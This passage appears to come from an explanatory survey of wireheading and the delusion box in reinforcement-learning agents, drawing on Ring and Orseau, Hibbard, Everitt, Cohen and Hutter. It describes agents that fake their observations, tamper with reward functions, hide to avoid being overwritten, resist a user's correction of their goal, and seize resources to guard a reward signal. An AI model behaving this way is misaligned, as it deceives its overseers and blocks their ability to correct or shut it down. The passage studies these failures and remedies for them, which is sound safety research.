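In these examples, an agent can stay deluded forever because nothing in the world can harm it. Ring and Orseau then make the agent mortal by placing its code in the inner environment, where other processes can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside that environment runs whatever code is stored there. The agent's action now has a third part, the proposed code for the next step, and each observation includes the code that the environment returns.

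For comparison, "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" defines a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can end up making the same choices as the survival agent.

The argument uses a special case with only two possible versions of the code: the original agent and a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The box changes the reward but lets other information through, so the original agent can watch for threats while it receives its false reward. The reward is 1 as long as the original code is running and 0 if the simpleton replaces it, which is the same as the survival agent's utility function. Since the reward-maximizing agent and the survival agent also look equally far ahead, the optimal version of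 one is the optimal version of the other.

Suppose the robot controls its own reward and there is a 10% chance that its owner will overwrite its code tonight. If hiding reduces that chance to 1%, it raises tomorrow's expected reward from 0.9 to 0.99. Watering the plant doesn't raise the expected reward unless letting the plant die would make the owner more likely to overwrite the code.

This result depends on what the replacement code would do. In Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent uses its original utility function to judge a future in which the new code chooses the actions. If the new code also kept the reward at 1, the original agent would lose nothing, because it values its own code only as a means of keeping the false reward coming. The simpleton case is good evidence that a deluded agent can have a strong motive to survive, but it doesn't show that every such agent does.

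A survival agent also has a weakness that the reinforcement-learning agent would share. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one of two actions deletes the agent's code for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

Survival is harder for the agents that have to blind themselves. A goal-seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before using the box. It might also pursue its goal without the box, if this is no more dangerous. A prediction-seeker needs to look at the world to avoid threats, but it risks a wrong prediction each time it looks. The knowledge-seeker also has to preserve its code, because it would learn nothing as a simpleton. But survival alone doesn't give it utility, because it also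 needs observations that it couldn't have predicted.

### Utility over whole histories

A utility function can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposes agents with a utility function over complete histories as an alternative to agents that maximise a reward. Such agents don't need an external reward.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider this the main advantage of utility functions over rewards, because a goal that refers to actions can rule out self-delusion. The robot's designer could assign a utility of 1 to every green picture, but 0 to any history in which the robot tapes a photograph over its lens. This works only against tricks the designer has thought of. The robot could still put a screen in front of the camera, or persuade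 a visitor to hold up a picture. A ban on touching the camera would also stop the robot from cleaning the lens. No list of forbidden actions helps when the deception comes from outside and the agent has done nothing to its inputs.

Dewey also proved that any agent A can be written as a maximiser of utility over histories. The utility of a history is 1 if every action in it is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this utility does exactly what A does. Everitt and colleagues use a version that gives full utility at each step when the latest action is the one A would take.

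The proof works even for agents whose choices seem inconsistent. Suppose someone chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No utilities for the three fruits can explain this, because the apple would have to be worth more than itself. But a utility over histories can give 1 whenever the person is offered an apple and a banana and takes the apple, and likewise for the other two pairs. The person's choices then maximise utility.

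For the same reason, saying that an agent maximises utility over histories explains very little about its behaviour. The description fits both the reinforcement-learning agent in its delusion box and a robot that never moves. Dewey had derived typical behaviour for reward maximisers, but acknowledged that he could not do so for this class because it contains every agent. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing which histories its utility function favours. The proof doesn't help a designer find a good function either, since the construction starts from the desired agent.

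In these models, a reward comes from the environment, whereas the agent calculates expected utility itself from imagined futures. Calling expected utility a "reward" therefore does not turn an agent that maximises utility over histories into a reward maximiser, so the translation cannot be reversed this way.

A better objection is that a physical agent must have some component that calculates its utility. This component is part of the world, just as a reward sensor is, so a capable agent could find a way to alter it. Whether the agent has a motive to do so depends on how it uses the component when it plans.

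### Predicting future scores or using the present evaluator

An agent's evaluator is the component that scores outcomes. One kind of agent predicts the scores its evaluator will produce in the future and chooses the plan with the highest predicted total. An observation-utility agent instead predicts the observations each plan would lead to and scores them with its current evaluator.

The evaluator in place at step k is eₖ, and the history up to that step is hₖ. An agent that predicts future scores maximises the expected sum of eₖ(hₖ), whereas an observation-utility agent deciding at step t maximises the expected sum of eₜ(hₖ). The only difference is whether the evaluator can change along with the history.

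Suppose the robot's evaluator gives 1 for a green picture and 0 for a brown one, and a neglected plant is healthy on half the days. The table shows what the robot should expect from each of the three plans it is considering for the next ten days.

| Plan | Sum of future scores | Score from the present evaluator | Days on which the plant is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 9 | 9 | 9 |
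| Rewrite the evaluator to return 1 every day, and neglect the plant | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Play the camera a video of a green plant, and neglect the plant | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A robot that predicts future scores will rewrite its evaluator. An observation-utility robot won't, because its current evaluator would give the resulting pictures only 5, which is less than it would give the pictures from watering. The robot therefore doesn't need a rule against rewriting its evaluator.

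Everitt and colleagues study this choice formally with agents that can rewrite themselves at any step. They distinguish three ways of valuing a plan. A hedonistic agent judges each future step with the utility function it will have by then, so it gets the highest possible value by adopting a function that returns 1 for everything. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it enter a command instead of a move. The command sets its utility to 1, and after that it has no reason to play well.

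An ignorant agent judges the future with its current utility function but assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, even if its code changes. The ignorant robot would expect to keep watering after rewriting its evaluator, so it would rate that plan 9, the same as leaving the evaluator alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent to self-modification in general, so it has no motive to damage itself but may do so by accident.

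A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how a modification would change its behaviour. It sees that the rewritten robot would neglect the plant, so it gives the plan a 5. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's initial rule for choosing actions is optimal in this sense, every rule it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. Hibbard had shown only that one of the optimal rules for such an agent makes no modifications. The newer theorem covers all optimal rules, including those that break ties in favour of modification.

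The theorem guarantees good actions only in the situations that the agent reaches. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the environment depend on the modifications.

The stability of a realistic agent can also be a disadvantage. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

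*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem of correction with a simulated grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the reward for either object by stepping on special squares. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets a reward for both rocks and diamonds and collects both.

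The paper traces a remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. At each step, the agent evaluates possible futures with its current reward function. This is the same idea as the observation-utility agent's, applied to reward functions, and the paper calls it current-RF optimisation. It comes in two versions, which behave differently on the grid:

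- If the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, it avoids both the user and the special squares. It then gathers rocks, as the mistaken function requires.
- If it plans as though its current function will always guide its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the special squares. The user corrects the function, and the agent gathers diamonds.

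The agent that accepts correction makes the same false assumption about its future as the ignorant agent of the earlier paper. This assumption can let an agent damage itself, but it can also remove a reason to resist its user. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* therefore leaves the designer to decide whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent that ignores future changes may also waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, pushing them out to make room for diamonds.

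An agent that plans with its current reward function may still have other reasons to change that function. If others can see the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reactions to a change would reveal something useful about the world, an agent that plans for changes might make one as an experiment. The paper rules out both motives by assumption, but warns that these assumptions won't hold in many real situations.

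### Playing the camera a video

The third plan in the robot's table, the video, gets 10 points whichever way the robot uses its evaluator. The current evaluator scores pictures, and the robot correctly predicts that the video will show it ten green pictures. The robot can know that the plant is dying behind the screen and still prefer the video, because its utility function counts only green pictures.

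Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that the chess program won't replace its utility function. The program may still alter the software that reports the state of the board. Ring and Orseau make a similar remark about the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Such a machine would still use a delusion box if its utility depends on what it observes, because the box would increase that utility and a proof of this would be correct.

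*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The two problems need separate fixes. Protecting the reward function, through better planning or by locking it away, doesn't protect the camera that supplies its inputs, and a camera that can't be fooled doesn't help if the agent can replace the reward function and has a motive to do so.

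Dewey's proof implies that some utility function over histories would make the robot refuse to play the video, since a robot that waters the plant and leaves its camera alone is also an agent. One candidate gives each day a utility equal to the probability that the plant is healthy, given the robot's entire history. Watering still scores about 9 over ten days. The video now scores 5, because the history includes the robot's decision to play it, and a green picture from a video is no evidence about the plant. But to calculate this utility, the robot needs a model of how its actions and pictures relate to the plant, which it wouldn't need to count green pictures. Hibbard's proposal uses such a model to define utility on the state of the world that the agent infers from its history.

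## Utility defined on the modelled state of the world

Hibbard took the idea of defining utility on a modelled state of the world from his own motives. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, because he couldn't hear them, believed they were resting. He cared about their happiness and judged from his mental model of them that they were reasonably happy.

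### Hibbard's two steps

The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history. Out of all its environment hypotheses, it picks the one that is most probable given the history h:

λ(h) = the hypothesis q that maximises P(h | q) · P(q)

This is Bayes' rule without the division by P(h), which is the same for every hypothesis and so can't change which one comes first.

The second step calculates utility from this model. Even a correct model usually leaves the hidden state uncertain, because several sequences of hidden states could have produced the same history. If z is one such sequence, and u(h, z) is the utility that the agent would assign if it knew that z had occurred, then

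u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, λ(h)) · u(h, z)

If the robot's history makes it 80% probable that the plant is healthy today, today's utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, whatever colour the latest picture was.

The result is still a number assigned to a history, so the agent can calculate it and choose actions by the same rule as before. But the observations now matter only as evidence about the hidden state. The history must also include the agent's actions, because otherwise the agent couldn't account for having blocked its own observations.

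The designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must contain a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", that the agent later matches to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or must keep searching. Hibbard accepts that his approach is impossible when the designer knows nothing about the environment, but he expects it to work for agents built to act in the physical world.

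### A variable that the agent cannot see

Hibbard's first example is a world with three hidden Boolean variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is true if exactly one of r and v was true on the previous step, and false otherwise, except that with probability 0.01 s takes the opposite value.

The agent sees s and v but never r. It also has a switch that serves as a delusion box. When the switch is on, the agent sees two values it has chosen instead of s and v. At each step it guesses r, and its utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. Its actions don't affect s, v or r.

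During a long training period, the agent learns how this world works. With the switch off, the two visible values usually run through a cycle of seven pairs. Only four different pairs are possible, so some recur with different successors. For example, "true, false" leads to "false, false" at one point in the cycle and to "true, true" at another. Something besides the visible values must therefore determine what comes next. The agent also finds that if it turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle has usually advanced as it would have with the switch off. This hidden part of the world keeps changing even while the agent sees values it made up itself.

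Hibbard wrote a short program to check that the agent could work out the rules. The program tried all 1,458 combinations of starting value and rules of the simplest form, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He concedes that coincidences in the data could still lead the agent to a wrong model, such as one in which s depends on the agent's guesses, but he considers this very unlikely after enough training.

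When the switch is off, the agent can match r every time, because r always equals the value of s it saw one step earlier. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the agent's accuracy as 0.99, but under his rules it is 1, because the unreliable transition affects only s.

With the switch on, the agent has to calculate s from the last values it saw, and each step has a 1% chance of a failure that the agent won't notice. The chance that no transition has failed after k blind steps is 0.99^k, or about 0.61 after 50 steps. The agent's accuracy falls more slowly, because a failure doesn't change every later value of r and two failures can cancel out. The last column of the table follows from Hibbard's rules.

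| Steps with the switch on | Chance that no transition has failed | Chance of matching r at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% |
| 100 | 37% | 66% |
| 200 | 13% | 55% |

An agent that left the switch on permanently would end up guessing at random, with an average utility of 0.5 instead of 1. Even a single blind step lowers its utility at the next step by 0.01, so it leaves the switch off.

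In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a visible variable s, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value of s. It can predict three steps out of four with certainty and is right half the time on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its view of s, the average falls to 0.5. If utility depended on the displayed value instead of s itself, the agent could display its own guesses and score 1 at every step.

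### When looking is worth something

Hibbard explains both results in the same way. The agent needs accurate estimates of the hidden state to get a high expected utility, and it has to keep observing to make them. He acknowledges that he has shown this by example and has not proved that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. He also points out that this reason to keep observing disappears in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model can calculate everything that will happen. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever be able to do this.

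This reply is incomplete, because randomness alone doesn't make looking worthwhile. In both of Hibbard's examples, the agent's utility depends on guessing correctly, so more information is always useful, but most goals aren't like this. The plant-watering robot keeps the plant healthy on 90% of days if it can see the plant and on 50% if it can't, so covering the lens lowers its expected utility by 0.4 a day. If watering on a timer also kept the plant healthy on 90% of days, the plant's health would be as random as before, but the pictures would no longer help the robot decide what to do. Covering the lens would then neither lower nor raise its expected utility, and the robot might cover it for some trivial reason, such as saving power.

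A state-based utility function removes the reward for self-delusion in general, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid deluding itself only when the lost information would have improved its choices. A designer who wants the robot to keep its camera working in all circumstances would have to add that to the goal.

Hibbard concedes that the agent's model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, plays this down by arguing that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true of gross errors, but a robot could be right about pistols, plants and watering cans and still be wrong about what a screen in front of its lens does, and that one error is enough to delude it.

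### Expected utility and expected perceived utility

In the same note, Hibbard explains why he doesn't become a drug addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his family, which would be bad for things he cares about now. His conclusion also depends on judging the future by his present motives, as the observation-utility agent does.

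*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) makes a similar point about beliefs. It considers an agent with a function that calculates the utility of the world from what the agent knows. The agent has two options. Option A leads to a poor state of the world but makes the agent believe the state is excellent. Option B leads to a good state, and the agent will know that it is good. The agent chooses A if it compares the values it predicts its function will return later, but chooses B if it applies the function now to the results it expects from each option.

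The robot could either water the plant or play its camera a video and then erase its memory of doing so. If it played the video, the neglected plant would be healthy on five of ten days, but the robot would later believe it had been healthy on all ten. Watering the plant would give nine healthy days. A robot that maximises expected perceived utility would play the video, because 10 is more than 9, whereas one that maximises expected utility would water the plant, because 9 is more than 5.

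The two quantities don't always differ. Let U be the true utility, and let m be whatever information the agent will have later. Suppose its later estimate is E[U | m], the expected value of U given m, calculated from its present beliefs about what each plan would lead to. The average of this estimate over everything the agent might come to know is

Σ_m P(m) · E[U | m] = E[U]

The law of total expectation applies to each plan separately, so an agent that ranks plans by expected perceived utility puts them in the same order as one that ranks them by expected utility. New evidence can raise the estimate in some cases only if it lowers the estimate in others.

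Suppose the robot thinks the plant is healthy with probability 0.7 and has three options. It can take an unaltered picture of the plant, put a filter on the lens that makes half of all sick plants look green, or play the video, which is green whatever the state of the plant.

| Method | Chance of green | Estimate after green | Estimate after brown | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest picture | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
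| Filter | 85% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Video | 100% | 0.7 | – | 0.7 |

The filter makes a green picture more likely but also makes it weaker evidence that the plant is healthy, and the two effects cancel exactly in the robot's average estimate. The robot therefore can't raise that average by manufacturing evidence, as long as it later interprets the evidence correctly. An unfiltered picture lets the robot judge whether the plant needs attention, an advantage the table doesn't show.

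### Three ways the equality fails

Erasing the memory of the video breaks the equality because the robot later treats the green pictures as if they came from an ordinary day. Forgetting alone would not break it, because the law of total expectation holds however little information m contains, provided the agent allows for all the ways it could have come to have that information. If the robot knows that it is the kind of robot that plays itself videos and erases the memory, it should give a green picture little weight. Orseau and Ring's formula for the probability of a memory is an attempt at this kind of calculation.

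A second failure comes from Hibbard's first step, which keeps only the most probable model. For the robot that doubts its camera, the probability that it is watching a recorded loop is 48% after 43 green pictures in a row and 51% after 44. The 44th picture therefore makes a robot that keeps only the most probable model switch models, and its estimate that the plant will be healthy tomorrow falls from 90% to 50%, whereas the estimate of a robot that averages over both hypotheses falls from 71% to 70%.

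Near such a switching point, a test that provides very little evidence can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a genuine feed passes a cable test 95% of the time and a looped feed passes it 90% of the time. A pass lowers the probability of a loop from 51% to just under 50%, and the robot switches back to the model in which the feed is genuine. Running the test raises the robot's average estimate for tomorrow from 0.5 to 0.87, although the test does nothing for the plant. If the robot instead weighted both hypotheses by their probabilities, its average estimate would be 0.70 before and after the test. A robot that used a single model and maximised perceived utility would have a motive to run such tests.

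The function in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* removes that motive. It takes two histories, the agent's current one and an imagined one. The agent fits its model to the current history and uses that model to evaluate the imagined one, so no imagined test result can change the model during the calculation. But the agent then plans as if its current model were certainly right. After 43 green pictures, the robot is sure that its feed is genuine, so it sees no point in holding its arm in front of the lens to check. One picture later, it would be just as sure that the feed was not genuine. An agent that keeps the full range of hypotheses, with their probabilities, has neither problem. Hibbard chose a single model mainly because one program that includes randomness can describe a random world, whereas it takes a large collection of deterministic programs to do so.

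In the third failure, the agent's hypotheses don't include the deception. After 60 green pictures, a robot that has never considered a recorded loop still assigns probability 0.9 to the plant being healthy, while a robot that has considered one assigns 0.56. An agent that hasn't considered deception can even prefer to delude itself. Suppose that in all of the robot's hypotheses the camera shows the plant as it is. The robot turns on a screen in front of the lens, and every picture after that is green. The only hypotheses that fit are those in which turning on the screen keeps the plant healthy. The robot therefore expects ten healthy days out of ten with the screen on and prefers this to watering.

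Here expected utility and expected perceived utility are again equal, at 10, but the plant is healthy on only five days. The law of total expectation relates the agent's present beliefs to its later ones, but does not guarantee that either set is true. Hibbard's first example avoids this failure because the agent has a long time to turn its switch on and off and see that the cycle continues either way, and because its hypothesis language can describe a switch. An agent that met a delusion box only once, or had no way to describe one, would lack these advantages.

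### Tampering with the input to the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats the delusion box as one case of a wider problem, tampering with the reward function's input. The designer assumes that this input, such as a camera picture, is related in a certain way to the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, such as the change when the agent turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it changes the relationship beyond the range the designer intended.

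This definition refers to the features that matter for the task because the camera's relationship to those features can change while its relationship to the world as a whole stays the same. If someone tapes a photograph over the lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but that is now the photograph instead of the plant.

The paper illustrates the problem with a variant of its grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent and the reward function share a camera that shows four squares, and the reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to the camera's view by stepping on a special square. The fake then stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a picture stuck to the lens. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

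An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason not to cover the lens, because it may need the view itself. Its motive to tamper is stronger if the reward function has a separate camera, which the agent can cover without blocking its own view.

An agent that judges the future with its present reward function has no motive to rewrite that function. Protecting the camera in the same way would mean having the agent judge the future with the camera's present relationship to the world, and an early version of the paper explains why this is hard. The reward function is a program, so the designer can give the agent a copy to run on imagined futures. But the designer usually can't write down the relationship between the world and the picture, because it depends on the light, the lens and everything that might come between the camera and the plant.

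The paper considers two remedies. One is a reward that depends on the whole history. In the grid, it could reward the agent only for stepping up, then right, and then stopping. Like Dewey's construction, it starts from the behaviour it is meant to produce. The other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal. The agent's predictive model condenses the history into a belief state, such as a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states, and the reward function takes this as its input. A picture can then affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes.

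Difficulties arise when the predictive model changes, through tampering or further training. Suppose there are two possible states, and the agent is 90% confident of the first. One model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour under the second, even though nothing in the world had changed. An agent that takes this into account may try to preserve its current model, even if a change would improve it, or to make sure the reward function changes with the model.

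If the agent instead plans as though it will always act on its present model, it has no motive to influence the model. The paper argues for this with a diagram in which arrows stand for direct causal influence. An agent can gain by changing something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For this agent, no such chain passes through its future models. The argument holds only if the reward function stays fixed and nothing in the environment responds directly to the agent's model or beliefs.

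Hibbard describes a similar conflict in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Utility calculated from an approximate model is also approximate and should improve as the agent learns, but the agent may have a motive to stop these improvements. Making them part of the agent's definition doesn't remove the conflict, because the agent may still be able to change its definition.

An agent with no motive to tamper with its model can still fail if the reward function misinterprets its beliefs. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise, the agent could collect reward by getting into belief states that the function misinterprets. A belief state is easy to interpret if it is a list of two probabilities,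 but if it is the internal state of a neural network, the designer has to find out which part refers to real diamonds and which to fake ones.

The belief state also has to contain the relevant information, and it can't contain more information than the history it summarises. Training a model to predict observations favours tracking the real diamonds only if they might affect what the agent sees later. They can in the grid, because the agent's view is clear at the start and adding a fifth fake clears it again. If a plant is behind a permanent recording, however, a model can predict every picture perfectly without representing the plant. A reward function defined on that model's beliefs would have no representation of the plant to use.

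### The easy and the hard delusion box

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, divides wireheading into an easy and a hard problem. The observation-utility agent solves the easy problem, in which the designer can supply the evaluator. The hard problem arises when the designer can't, for instance because the goal is to satisfy a person, whom the agent could manipulate into being easier to satisfy.

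Demski suggests dividing the delusion-box problem in the same way. The easy part is a box that the agent's model represents correctly, which Hibbard's kind of utility function handles. When the agent plans, it knows that what the box shows isn't real, so it sees no benefit in using the box. If it enters the box by accident, it still gets no false utility, as long as it knows it has done so. The hard part is that nobody can build a perfect model of the real world, so a designer would need some way to ensure that the agent also avoids "generalized delusion boxes", which its model doesn't represent as delusions.

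Suppose the robot has learned that videos, photographs and screens are no evidence about the plant, and then it finds a silk plant in a cupboard. It has learned about plants only from pictures, and nothing in its model distinguishes silk leaves from living ones. If it puts the silk plant in the pot, its model will show a healthy plant every day. None of the earlier precautions applies, because the camera is working properly and the robot remembers everything it did. Judging the plan by the robot's present beliefs doesn't help either, because those beliefs contain the mistake. Later pictures could correct the mistake, since a silk plant never grows, but only if the robot has a hypothesis that connects growth with being alive, and by then the owner may have lost the real plant.

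Searching for the best plan makes such errors more likely to matter. The early version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that systems which plan with a learned model often find plans that score well in the model and badly in reality. It considers this less dangerous than other kinds of tampering, because it usually just makes the agent ineffective. That may be so when the errors are crude. But suppose the robot compares a thousand plans. Its model correctly values 999 of them, all at 9 or less, but rates the last at 10 when it is worth only 5. The robot will choose the last plan.

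## Learning what has value from reward reports that may be false

A designer who can't write down a utility function can let the agent learn one from people's reports. The owner of the plant-watering robot could look at the plant each evening and press 1 or 0 on a keypad, and the robot would use these ratings to work out what the owner wants. But the ratings also fit the hypothesis that only the number on the keypad matters.

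### The world or the signal

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne described this ambiguity in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen and Hutter give an example in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A reinforcement-learning agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. Every past reward matches both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. If the reward is the number on the box, the agent should improve the world, but if it is the number the camera sees, the agent should put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

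The agent can distinguish the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera, with a different number from the one on the box, and checking which number it gets as a reward. It will get the number on the paper, because its reward is whatever the camera reads. After the test, it will try to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

Whether the test is worth running depends on its cost. Suppose the robot earns an average of 0.9 a day by watering, and that it assigns probability p to the hypothesis that its reward depends on the keypad alone. To find out, it lets the plant wilt for a day and presses 1 itself. If its reward depends on the plant, it loses 0.9 and goes back to watering. If its reward depends on the keypad, it can press 1 every day from then on and gain 0.1 a day. With N days left, the test pays if

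0.1 · N · p > 0.9 · (1 − p)

With 1,000 days left, p has to exceed 0.9%; with 100 days left, 8.3%; and on the last day, 90%.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the six assumptions of the 2022 paper. In simplified wording, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
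3. It probably has no large prior bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the signal.
4. A test that separates the two hypotheses is possible and costs little according to both.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

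Under Assumptions 1 to 4, the agent runs the test and then pursues the signal. If Assumptions 5 and 6 also hold, this pursuit endangers people. The agent can always use more energy to make its camera a little safer, so it competes with humans for energy and wins.

Critics of the first assumption argue that a system trained with rewards need not try to maximise reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out what produces the score and then do that. This shows that a capable agent must treat reward as evidence of success. But the agent could still want to win the game and use the score only to learn what winning involves, in which case it would not value a forged score.

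Cohen himself describes agents for which other assumptions fail. An agent that has only ever seen chess boards may strongly favour the intended goal, because "the world is a chess board and winning is rewarded" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that stores the reward. He expects this protection to disappear for agents that work in the real world, since they need a model of it anyway. A very cautious agent might decline to run the test, and an agent that plans only a short way ahead would gain little from it, as the robot's last day shows. Developers could also seal the agent and its operator in a box during each task, so the agent could not reach whatever supplies its reward.

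He thinks that few developers will take such precautions unless they are trying to avoid this problem. For instance, he gives a 3% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 90% of very advanced agents, and says that he has biased such figures towards optimism. These are personal estimates, and no experiment supports them. The argument that an agent will pursue the signal is stronger, but it applies to agents whose goal is the reward they receive, and a designer could change that goal.

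### Reward as evidence about utility

Everitt and Hutter make this change in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent tries to maximise an unknown utility function u* that depends on the state of the world, and it uses rewards to learn u*. In state s, the true reward is u*(s). A delusion function d_s, which is part of the state, converts this into the observed reward, r = d_s(u*(s)). If the sensor is accurate, d_s leaves the true reward unchanged.

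The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B concerns what will happen, and includes the probability B(s | a) that action a leads to state s and the probability B(r | s) that the agent will observe reward r in s. C concerns what is valuable, and starts with a prior probability C(u) for each candidate utility function u. C(r | s), the probability that r is the true reward in s, is the sum of the priors of all the functions that assign s the value r.

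These beliefs can differ. A chess agent that has fixed its sensor at 1 is certain to observe a reward of 1, so B(1 | s) = 1. But if it knows nothing about which positions are wins, and the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, then C(1 | s) may be only 1/3.

When the agent observes a reward r in state s, it discards every utility function that gives s a different value and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This yields an updated belief C(u | s, r). The agent then values an action by

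V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

where the sum covers all states, rewards and utility functions. For each possible outcome, the agent works out what it would then believe about utility, and uses those later beliefs to value the state.

This seems to make the agent care about the state, but it doesn't. Every utility function that survives the update gives s the value r, so their average is also r. The formula reduces to

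V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

which is the expected observed reward. Without a further constraint, the agent makes the same choices as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that can either keep the position neutral or lose. The agent considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The true one, with a prior of 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss. The other, with a prior of 1/3, assigns 1 to a loss. If the agent loses on purpose and alters its sensor to report 1, only the second function fits the report. The agent will then be certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0.

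An agent that interprets its evidence correctly can't raise its average estimate by manufacturing evidence. The chess agent can raise its estimate this way because it uses B to predict that the altered sensor will report 1 in any case, but uses C to interpret the report as if it were honest.

### Permitting only actions on which the beliefs agree

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if the two sets of beliefs match in every state the action might lead to, meaning that B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r. An honest loss meets this condition, because B and C both assign probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. A loss with the altered sensor doesn't, because B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1.

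The proof that this removes the incentive to tamper takes two steps. Let [u(s) = r] be 1 if u gives s the value r, and 0 otherwise. For a permitted action, C(r | s) can replace B(r | s), so the agent's average later belief in any utility function u is

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) · C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s) = C(u)

C(r | s) cancels, and exactly one reward r satisfies u(s) = r. On average, then, the agent expects to believe in u exactly as much as it does now. Putting this into the formula for the value of an action gives

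V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation. The chess agent now values a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn what has value from reward reports that may be false. Everitt and Hutter compare the agent to someone looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change his belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering with the reward is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of his eyes.

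A designer could get the same final formula more directly by building an agent that always maximises utility according to its current beliefs about u. But if those beliefs changed with each new reward, the agent's goal would change too, so it might try to stop learning, like the realistic agent described earlier. The constrained agent avoids this problem because its goal from the start is to maximise utility according to what it will believe later.

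The designer doesn't have to list the forms of tampering or find out whether the agent thinks its sensor is accurate, which would be hard if the agent's model were a neural network. But B and C must agree wherever the sensor is accurate, and there is no known robust way to ensure this. Everitt and Hutter suggest putting the agent in a few states where its reward is certainly accurate and solving for the prior C that matches B in those states.

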